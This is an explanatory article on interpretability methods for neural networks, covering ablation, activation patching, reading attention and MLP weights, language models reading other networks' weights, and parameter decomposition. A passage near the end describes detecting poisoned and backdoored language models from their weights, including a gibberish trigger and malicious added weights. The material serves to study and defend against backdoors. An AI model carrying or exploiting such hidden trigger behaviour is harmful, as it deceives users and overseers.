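# Perturbation and retraining methods for studying how neural networks compute

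## What it means to explain a network's computation

Perturbation and retraining methods are experimental ways to find out how an artificial neural network computes its outputs. In a perturbation study, a researcher changes something inside a trained network, such as the output of a single unit, and measures how the network's answer changes. In a retraining study, the researcher trains the network again with different data, a different training goal or a different design, and compares the new network with the old one. Both methods belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside models as well as what they output. This research is needed because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

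Researchers differ on what counts as an explanation. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, sort the field into four approaches. Behavioural work compares inputs with outputs without examining the network's internals. Attributional work scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Concept-based work looks for high-level ideas, such as honesty, in a network's internal values. Mechanistic work starts from the smallest parts and tries to recover the causal steps from input to output. The label "mechanistic" gives little idea of what a paper's experiments establish, because people use it in several ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that the strictest technical use requires a claim about cause and effect, that a broader one covers any study of a model's internals, and that people also use the word for a research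 community or for the whole field.

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(-2) = 0.

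The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a network learns in training, including the constants. They stay fixed when people use the network, and they determine its response to every possible input. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input, so a record of them covers only the inputs that someone ran.

Training starts from random weights and reduces a quantity called the loss, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

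new weight = old weight - step size × gradient

Gradient descent does not change a weight whose gradient is zero, however large the loss is. Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from weights that are already trained. Retraining starts from newly initialized weights, with the data, loss or architecture changed.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

Many of the networks studied in this field are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens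 of thousands in large ones.

Two kinds of layer add to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of neurons that work on each position separately. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head performs two separable calculations. The first determines how much weight each earlier position receives, and the second determines which part of the vectors at those positions the head copies and in what form. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

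Attention heads in the same layer work in parallel and add their outputs, as Elhage and colleagues show by rewriting the standard formula. A researcher can therefore remove one head's term from the sum without changing the other heads in that layer. Later layers, however, take in the altered sum and may respond to it, in some language models by making up for part of what the missing head contributed.

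### Induction heads

Induction heads, which appear in many studies, are attention heads that complete a sequence of the form A B ... A with B, whatever the tokens A and B are. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat", and raises the logit for "sat".

The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position just after it. The position holding "sat" therefore also contains information about "cat", and the induction head matches the current "cat" against that information. Because these steps must happen in sequence, an ordinary single-layer transformer cannot implement the mechanism.

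Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads work from the weights of transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. This analysis is much harder for larger models, and in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. They give a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and increases that token's logit. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type, which copies whole words made of several tokens. Without a qualifier, "induction head" means the original type, which copies single tokens.

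### Four claims about one component

A paper might report that a certain head "does induction". The head is the component, meaning the part being studied. A reader could interpret this report in four ways.

It might mean that the head's weights would produce the copying if the head received a suitable input. This is a claim about what a component could compute, and researchers support it by reading the weights. The result holds for all inputs, but it doesn't establish whether the head ever receives a suitable one.

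Or it might mean that the head does copy on natural inputs, those the network meets in normal use. To show that, researchers run the network on such inputs and record its activations. A high score on the random-token test is little evidence of how often the head copies in ordinary prose, because random tokens are not natural text. But whatever text researchers choose, recording activations alone doesn't show which information the network uses. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes information that an observer can find in activations from information that the network causally uses. A researcher may train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations, and it may succeed perfectly even though nothing later in the network uses that property.

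Researchers test whether the trained network depends on the head by using interventions, which are deliberate changes to activations or weights. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher replaces the head's contribution with zero, an average or another uninformative value. If the output changes, the network depends on the head for the inputs and replacement value tested.

In small language models, a head's activity can be a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) scored the heads of eight small open models for induction. The top scores ranged from 0.869 in Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) to 0.978 in Pythia-160M, while a random head would score about 0.011. By this measure, all eight models have induction heads. The experimenters then set the highest-scoring head in each model to zero and compared the damage on a synthetic copying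 task with the damage from removing each of 24 random heads. The damage was 9.57 standard deviations above the random-head average in OPT-125M, 4.25 in Pythia-160M and 2.07 in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head. An induction score near 1 is therefore poor evidence of how much a model relies on that head, though a model with several induction heads could also lose one without much damage.

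Olsson and colleagues also graded their own evidence. They studied in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text, and argued that induction heads cause most of it. They rated their case as strong for small models without MLPs and medium for small models with them. For their full-scale models, they had no ablations and relied mainly on correlations.

The remaining claim is that a network must learn an induction head to do the task. No experiment on one trained network can establish this, because a network with different weights might do the task another way. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Position* that most researchers study which computations a model performs and not why they developed, and that those who find a circuit (a set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour) in GPT-2 Small typically do not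 know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a copy trained from another random start. Retraining provides direct evidence. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), models whose induction heads the experimenters reset during training formed such heads again, which shows a strong tendency but not yet a requirement. Fine-tuning addresses the narrower question of what gradient descent can reach from one particular set of trained weights.

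The word "necessary" causes much of the confusion here. After an ablation, it means that this network, with these weights, needs the component, but people easily take it to mean that every network that could do the task needs it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of problem in a pilot study that compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence reported for each. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The researchers attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, but a reader who takes such claims at face value will often believe too much.

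### A network with three units

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the claims separate. Its input s is always 0 or 1, and its task is to output the same value. It has three internal units and one output:

h1 = s

h2 = s

h3 = ReLU(s - 1.5)

y = 1 - ReLU(1 - h1 - h2) - 2 × h3

The network does its task perfectly. When s is 0, all three units are 0 and y = 1 - 1 - 0 = 0. When s is 1, h1 and h2 are both 1, the ReLU in the last line receives -1 and returns 0, and y = 1.

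A researcher can tell from the weights that two units copy the input and that a third, h3, would lower the output if s exceeded 1.5. But s never exceeds 1 on natural inputs, so h3 is 0 on all of them. To discover this, the researcher needs to know the range of s as well as the weights.

Recorded activations confirm that h3 stays inactive and that h1 and h2 always match s, but they do not show whether the output uses both copies. If the last line left out h2, y would still equal s and the recorded values of h2 would not change.

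Interventions give the following outputs:

| Change to the network | y when s = 0 | y when s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| h1 set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h3 set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 set to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating any single unit leaves the output unchanged, so the test can't distinguish h3, which contributes nothing to the output, from h1 and h2, which produce it. Only ablating h1 and h2 together shows that the network depends on the pair. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares such cases to two people who each throw a rock at the same bottle at the same moment. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Testing every combination would solve the problem here, because three units give only seven sets to ablate, but twenty units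 give more than a million.

The last row of the table shows a check that takes less work. It sets h1 to 1, its value when s is 1. On an input of 0, this amounts to activation patching, which means replacing an activation with the one the same network computed on a different input. The output changes from 0 to 1, so h1 alone is enough to produce the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this arrangement as an OR gate and distinguishes components that are necessary to maintain a behaviour from components that are sufficient to restore it. Here h1 and h2 are each sufficient but not necessary.

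It is uncertain how often language models contain exact duplicates of this kind. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated them in large models, and that components with similar effects usually add to one another, in which case removing one has a measurable effect. The interventions on h1 and h2 also don't settle which is the mechanism and which is the spare, because every row of the table fits both descriptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports the same difficulty on a larger scale, with many different computational descriptions fitting small networks trained to act as logic gates.

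If s is set to 3, the first two units become 3, h3 becomes 1.5, and y = 1 - 0 - 3 = -2. Without h3 the output would be 1, so the unit has a large effect. But 3 is off-distribution, unlike any input the network receives in normal use, and the network never outputs -2 in normal use either. The experiment supports a claim about what h3 could do, but listing h3 among the parts that copy s would be a mistake. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses a similar case in language models, where a patch can produce the expected output through components that are normally dormant. The finding is still useful to anyone who plans to run the network on a wider range of inputs.

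A researcher can use fine-tuning or retraining to test whether the rest of the network can learn the task after h1 and h2 are permanently deleted. With both gone, y is 0 for either input. Fine-tuning fails because the ReLU in h3 receives -1.5 and -0.5 on inputs of 0 and 1. Its slope is zero for negative values, so h3's incoming weight and constant get no gradient. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) describes the same effect in larger networks, where a neuron that outputs zero on the entire training set receives no gradient on its incoming weights and has difficulty recovering. The weight from h3 to the output also stays fixed, because its gradient is proportional to h3, which is 0. Gradient descent can change only the constant part of the output. If the loss is the squared error and both inputs are equally common, y settles at 0.5 for each input, halfway between the two right answers.

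A unit's silence is less permanent than the example suggests, because in a deeper network the earlier layers can change until the unit receives positive values again. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) remarks that ReLU units rarely stay dead for a whole training run.

Retraining failed because of its starting point, since one unit is enough for the task. If the researcher instead starts from fresh weights that make h3 = ReLU(s), with an output weight of +0.5, the network first computes y = 0.5 × s. Every relevant gradient is now active, and gradient descent can bring y up to s. Copying the input therefore does not require h1 or h2, although the original network depended on having at least one of them. It does require some unit that responds to s, because otherwise the output could not vary. A fresh start can also fail. If h3 = ReLU(s) begins with the old output weight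 of -2, then y is -2 when it should be 1, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to make h3 smaller. Small steps of gradient descent lower its incoming weight and constant until the unit outputs zero on both inputs and is dead again. A single failed retraining run may therefore be due only to its starting weights.

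## Reading the trained weights

A network's weights fully determine what it computes, so a researcher can in principle work out its behaviour without running it. But a weight only gives the strength of a connection between two things, and it means little until the researcher knows what those things are. Reading weights therefore works best near the network's inputs and outputs, where the weights connect to pixels or tokens.

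### Curve detectors

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues claimed that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. The test case was a family of neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 7 million weights. *Curve Detectors* (2020) explains the choice. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons track anything meaningful, but most accepted that first-layer neurons detect edges, and a curve is a modest step beyond an edge. Artificial curves are also easy to generate.

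In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then used the weights to work out how the network builds these neurons from line and edge detectors in earlier layers. InceptionV1 applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, so the grid connecting a line detector to a curve neuron shows where the line should lie. Broadly, the weights are positive where a line would follow the arc and negative where it would cut across it.

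To check this account, the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, without training, and showed both networks synthetic curves. The handmade neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations. A badly wrong account would probably have failed this test. But the test used only synthetic curves, and some of the trained neurons' weights may serve other purposes in photographs. The researchers also had to know what the earlier neurons detect before they could interpret the connecting weights.

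### The two matrices of an attention head

Elhage and colleagues applied the same idea to their small transformers without MLPs, where tokens supply a known meaning at both ends.

Let x_i be the residual stream vector at position i. An attention head multiplies it by three learned matrices to make a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q x_i

k_i = W_K x_i

v_i = W_V x_i

The score for attending from position i back to position j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j:

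score(i, j) = q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ij, which are positive and add up to 1 over the earlier positions and the current one. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

An attention head's four weight matrices affect the model's behaviour only through two products. The query-key product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends, and the output-value product, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what it writes. Reading W_Q alone could mislead, since doubling it and halving W_K would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

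In a one-layer model, x_i is just the current token's embedding, if one ignores position. Writing W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the matrix that produces logits, a researcher can express both products as tables over tokens:

attention table = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

output table = W_U W_OV W_E

An entry in the first table shows how strongly one token attends to another. An entry in the second shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has roughly 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database, because the algorithm is fully known but the contents are too large for anyone to remember.

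The tables did explain some odd behaviour. One head can learn to make "in mind" and "at bay" more likely when "keep" appears earlier in the text. The attention table links "keep" to "in" and "at", while the output table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Neither table links all three words, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind".

Because the table is so large, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarize copying. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that M v = λ v, where λ is the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue of the output table corresponds roughly to a group of tokens that raise their own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model showed significant copying.

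"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" warns that positive eigenvalues don't prove that a matrix copies tokens. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 2.5) and (-1.5, -1) has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, but its last entry, -1, means that the second token lowers its own logit.

### How two heads make an induction pattern

With two layers, the input to a second-layer head includes whatever the first layer added. Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous position. The vector at position j is then approximately

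x_j = W_E t_j + W_OV(prev) W_E t_(j-1)

where t_j stands for the token at position j, written as a list of zeros with a single 1, and W_OV(prev) belongs to the previous-token head. Putting this into the score formula for a second-layer head gives several terms. The important one pairs the current token, t_i, with the token just before position j:

t_iᵀ [W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV(prev) W_E] t_(j-1)

If the matrix in square brackets has large diagonal entries, the score is high wherever the token before position j equals the current token. An induction head finds its match this way, and if its output table also copies, the head raises the logit of the token at position j. Elhage and colleagues call this combination of heads K-composition, because the first head changes the second head's keys.

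If the derivation is right, both the bracketed matrix and the output table should have mostly positive eigenvalues. In the two-layer model the researchers examined, every induction head was at the extreme positive end on both. They had selected these heads partly for their large K-composition terms, but a large term need not be positive, so the selection alone does not explain the result. They later corrected a published diagram of the composition scores because of a software bug, so long chains of matrix products need checking too.

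### Why MLP layers resist, and a version that does not

The derivation works because, once the attention weights are known, everything else is multiplication and addition. An ordinary MLP layer computes W_out ReLU(W_in x), and a researcher can't multiply the two matrices together because the ReLU between them makes different neurons active for different x. For any one pattern of active neurons, the layer is an ordinary matrix (with constants), but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

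A neuron's inputs also interact. A neuron computing ReLU(a + b - 1) outputs 1 if a and b are both 1, but 0 if only one of them is, so listing the separate effects of a and b can't describe it. Elhage and colleagues made much less progress on MLP layers, which they say hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the layer instead of the analysis. A bilinear layer has two input matrices and multiplies their results element by element:

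g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Each hidden value is a product of two weighted sums, so it contains only products of pairs of inputs. Suppose a researcher wants to know what drives one output, such as the score for the digit 5. They add up the pairwise terms that feed it and collect them in a single matrix Q, so that the output equals xᵀQx. They can make Q symmetric without changing any output. Q then has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors v_i of length 1, and

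output = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

This formula reproduces the layer's computation of that output exactly. In the smallest case, a layer that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂, has eigenvalues of 1/2 and -1/2, and the formula becomes [(x₁ + x₂)² - (x₁ - x₂)²] / 4, which equals x₁x₂. The eigenvectors don't interact, so a researcher can study them one at a time and drop those with small eigenvalues.

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with a single bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing. For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter. The top two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top of the digit in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. For clothing, the eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine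 similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In models trained without regularization, some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels at the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting that the researchers could find without test images.

Pearce and colleagues also took a puzzle from an interpretability contest, in which a classifier answers "true" if an image resembles one particular image of the digit 1 or its negative. Previous solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. With a bilinear layer, one large eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was the hidden target. But the method doesn't work on the contest's original network, so they had to train their own version.

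The results on language are more limited. In a small language model, researchers found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next token after a negation such as "not". They read the interactions between the layer's input and output directions from its weights, but they needed data to identify meaningful directions, which they took from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to split activations into simpler parts. The analysis also works only on models that contain bilinear layers, which perform slightly worse than the gated layers common in current models.

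### Naming directions in CLIP

The CLIP model places images and captions in one shared space, which gives researchers another way to attach meaning to weights. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) studied the last four layers of a CLIP image encoder that has 24 layers of 16 heads each. They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts, to split each head's output-value matrix into 64 parts. Each part reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, and its singular value gives the strength of the link.

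The method labels a direction by projecting it into the shared space and approximating it as a sum of a few text phrases. It picks phrases one at a time, favouring those that explain the remaining part of the direction and resemble the phrases already chosen. The phrases for one direction were "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and those for another were "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

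These labels are coherent partly because the algorithm prefers similar phrases. Editing the weights provides better evidence. Gentile and colleagues report that raising or lowering chosen singular values, without retraining, made the model less sensitive to misleading cues and improved its classification. Their method uses no images, but it relies on what CLIP's text encoder has learned to supply the meaning. It also leaves out the query-key matrix, although, as they note, how much a head writes in some direction depends on its attention as well as on how well the input matches the direction it reads.

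### Language models as readers

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read small networks' weights printed as text. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Anthropic's Claude, lists the original tests. Astra named the game that each of four networks plays, without tools or a list of candidates. It also named the shape that each of three image generators with 23,824 weights draws. It was given only the middle blocks of three language models with 7.2 million parameters, and it identified their training language and listed exactly the heads that copy.

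Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) confirmed part of this in a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they were using the weights. The language-model tests relied less on unaided reading, because Astra could run Python. It found the copying heads by multiplying weight matrices, much as Elhage and colleagues had.

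Each game network takes as input a ten-by-ten grid with labelled channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If a cell is always empty during training, its weights receive no gradient and stay near their small starting values. The first layer is therefore close to a map of where things appeared, which explains the game results. A person who plots the size of its weights can see the paddle's row in Breakout.

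To test whether Astra read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original test. In a Whac-A-Mole game, Astra found all nine holes and named the game in every run. When given an earlier network that used only six holes, it found those six. But it wrongly inferred that the player caught moles by stepping on them; the player had to choose the "do nothing" action. In another game, it never identified a spaceship as the source of the bullets. It did better in one of three runs on a shooting game, where it used the fact that the player never left the middle row to infer that "up" and "down" must fire shots.

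Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, removed the channel labels and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each, but no tools. One had learned CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with four vehicle classes and six animal classes. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but it named the outputs in the dataset's usual order and was wrong about all nine class pairs it interpreted. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs, and labeled the output for trees "frog".

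Most of Ahmed's conditions had only one run, and any reader might find it impossible to follow 125,000 weights by hand. Still, Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle, which is consistent with the game results. Correctly naming a famous dataset is weak evidence that a reader has understood the network.

Detecting hidden behaviour is a harder and more useful test. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two language models of 190 million parameters, one of which had been poisoned to write gibberish in response to a keyword. Astra picked the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. It noticed that some rare tokens had trained embeddings, which were probably traces of the gibberish, though Astra took them for the keyword. When the poison came from later fine-tuning, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random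 guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. Astra also identified which of two sets of added weights for an 800-million-parameter model was malicious in 23 of 32 trials. Random guessing would rarely match that score, but the trials reused only four sets of weights. Astra never identified the keyword or described the malicious behaviour.

Another approach is to train a model to read the weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter model, to read transformers of about 2,000 parameters. At first they had it calculate a whole MLP block in one pass, and its accuracy stalled at 45%. It had learned to ignore the MLP weights and use the block's input, which the residual stream passes along anyway. When it did only the matrix multiplications and ordinary code did the rest, it predicted the outputs of small transformers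 it had not seen with 99% accuracy.

Kabra and colleagues then trained a version of the oracle to answer questions about harmless faults, such as dead neurons, and tested it on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. In the standard case it scored 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of clean and backdoored networks. At the setting that caught 94% of backdoored networks, it flagged 20% of clean ones. It averaged 0.81 across a mix of attacks and 0.74 on backdoors that mostly bypassed the attention weights. A handmade statistic that did well on standard backdoors scored only 0.516 on that last type. The oracle appears to detect side effects of backdoors without finding the mechanism.

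A network's readability also depends on where its weights came from. Astra can write networks as well as read them, and in the network it wrote for Breakout, only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models independently translated that network into Python code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. A trained network of the same design uses nearly all its weights, so this result is weak evidence that trained networks can be read this way.

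### Claims that cover every input

Backdoors show why people still try to read weights despite these results. Recording activations can reveal a backdoor only if one of the chosen inputs contains the trigger, but the backdoor is present in the weights whether or not anyone knows the trigger.

Weights can also support proofs. Consider a transformer with one attention head that must output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Testing every sequence takes 64⁴ runs, about 16.8 million. The attention and output tables have only 4,096 entries each. Suppose the attention table shows that a larger number always scores at least 5 more than a smaller one, whatever the final token is. By the softmax formula, the largest number then receives at least

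1 / (1 + 3e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.98

of the attention. Suppose also that, according to the output table, attending to the largest number puts its logit at least 10 above any other, and attending to a smaller number favours a wrong answer by at most 20. The right answer then wins by at least 0.98 × 10 - 0.02 × 20 = 9.4 on every sequence. A full proof would also have to bound the effects of position and of the path that bypasses the head.

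In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a sequence and proved lower bounds on their accuracy with 102 different proof strategies. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the errors add up, though in practice many cancel. This makes the method hard to extend to large models, which have far more of these errors.

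### Weights that look meaningful and are not

Some of this unstructured residue comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the pressure to overlap features is strong.

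Suppose a network represents three features, A, B and C, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a two-dimensional space, so the dot product of any two is -0.5. If a later neuron is meant to respond to B and its input weights equal B's direction, multiplying out the weights gives a connection of 1 from B and -0.5 from each of A and C. The negative connections are interference weights, which exist only because three directions don't fit in two dimensions without overlapping, but they look like inhibition by A and C.

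If A and B never occur together, the -0.5 weight has no effect, because the neuron's ReLU turns a negative total into zero. If they do occur together, the interference lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0.5. The same weight would appear if the network had learned to use A as evidence against B, so researchers can't tell from the weight alone which explanation is right. They have tried to get connections they can interpret directly, either by splitting weights into parameter components or by training transformers with most weights at zero.

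A connection with a clear function may still have little effect on a model's performance. Elhage and colleagues could identify the paths through a two-layer model from its weights, but they needed data to decide which ones to study. In some of these paths, one attention head copies information that another has already moved. To test whether these paths mattered, they ran the model on text, saved its attention patterns, and ran it again with the patterns fixed and those paths removed. The loss hardly changed, so they ignored the paths.

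The same problem affects singular vectors, because the direction a matrix amplifies most may be one that its inputs rarely contain. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this in the language model Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text. At layer 12, singular vectors of the whole MLP output matrix each captured on average only 0.015 more of the layer's output (as a share of its squared length) than random directions did, while singular vectors from blocks of the same matrix captured 0.122 more than random directions.

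The other two kinds of matrix, which feed the MLP neurons and produce the attention values, failed the tests when Manvi and Tajreen took them straight from the model. They passed only after the researchers adjusted them using activations recorded on the text. The researchers chose the pass marks themselves and kept the best of several settings, so the passes are weaker evidence than the failures. In this model, the weights alone did not identify the directions that these matrices use on ordinary text.

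## Splitting weights into parts by testing what can be removed

When the weights alone do not show which directions a network uses, researchers can use parameter decomposition, which relies on data to decide how to split the weights. They write a trained network's weights as a sum of vectors, called parameter components, and search for suitable components by removing (ablating) them in different combinations and measuring how the output changes. The result describes the original weights, which stay fixed throughout, but the evidence for it comes from these ablations.

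The approach assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they form one vector. When the network uses the fact, changing its weights along that vector changes the output. On other inputs, a researcher should be able to remove the vector without changing the output.

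### What counts as a part

A good set of components meets four requirements. The components add up to the original weights. On any one input, the network needs only a few of them. On that input, a researcher can remove the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. Each component is simple, since otherwise the whole network would qualify as a single component. Papers on these methods call the first requirement faithfulness, a word that usually refers to how closely an explanation reproduces what the full network does. The requirement here is stricter, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.

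The newer methods build components from the simplest possible matrices. If U_c and V_c are vectors, the matrix U_c V_cᵀ measures how much of V_c its input contains and writes that amount of U_c. Such a matrix has rank one, and researchers split each weight matrix into a sum of them:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

These rank-one pieces are called subcomponents, and a full component may combine several of them from different matrices.

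Singular value decomposition has the same form, but it never gives more parts than the matrix's rank. Parameter decomposition can give more, which matters when features overlap. For example, the three features A, B and C from the discussion of interference weights have directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. If these directions are the columns of W in a small network that computes y = ReLU(WᵀWx), each column supplies one rank-one part, so W has three parts although its rank is two. When the input contains only A, WᵀWx is (1, -0.5, -0.5) and the output is (1, 0, 0). Scaling the parts for B and C by any factors m_B and m_C between 0 and 1 changes the first vector to (1, -0.5 m_B, -0.5 m_C) but leaves the output the same. The network therefore needs only A's part on this input. In a toy network of this type, Braun and colleagues' method found one component per feature.

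The phrase "in any combination" rules out some explanations that fit the data for the wrong reason. Suppose a network computes y = 3s, and s is always 1 or 2. A bad decomposition could have one component of 3 for each input and a leftover of -3. These add up to 3, and each component gives the right answer on its own input if the researcher removes everything else. But removing only the leftover doubles the output, and removing only the other input's component reduces it to 0. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) justifies the rule with a larger version of this example, a lookup table with one component for every training input, which reproduces the network perfectly but does not explain how it works.

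The rule doesn't settle every case. In the three-unit network described earlier, a researcher can remove the incoming weight of either h1 or h2 when s is 1, but not both. If those weights are separate parts, one of them has to count as needed, and the four requirements don't determine which.

### From gradients to random removal

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues published attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into components that each have as many parameters as the whole network. For each input, they used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered to the output, then ran the network with only the k highest-rated components and trained these to reproduce the original output. Two further losses kept the sum of the components close to the original weights and penalized components that used many directions or layers. APD recovered the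 known mechanisms of three toy networks with only small errors.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey set out to fix three faults in APD. It needed too much memory because every component was as large as the network. It worked only for a narrow range of settings, including k, the number of components in use, which the researcher had to choose but usually didn't know. It also relied on gradients, which are often a poor estimate of what happens when something is removed. In the three-unit network, for example, when s is 1, the ReLU that combines h1 and h2 receives -1, where its slope is zero. The gradient estimate is therefore zero for both units, even though removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

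Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) solves the memory problem with rank-one subcomponents. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers to store. To replace both k and the gradient estimates, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey trained a predictor of each subcomponent's causal importance, a number g_c that is 1 if the network needs the subcomponent on the current input and 0 if a researcher can remove it freely. One round of training goes as follows:

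1. Run the original network on an input and record its activations and output.
2. Use the activations to predict g_c for every subcomponent.
3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, and calculate the scaling factor m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c) r_c.
4. Run the network again with each weight matrix replaced by Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ, and compare the two outputs.
5. Use gradient descent to adjust the subcomponents and the predictor so that the outputs match more closely, the importances are smaller and the subcomponents add up more nearly to W.

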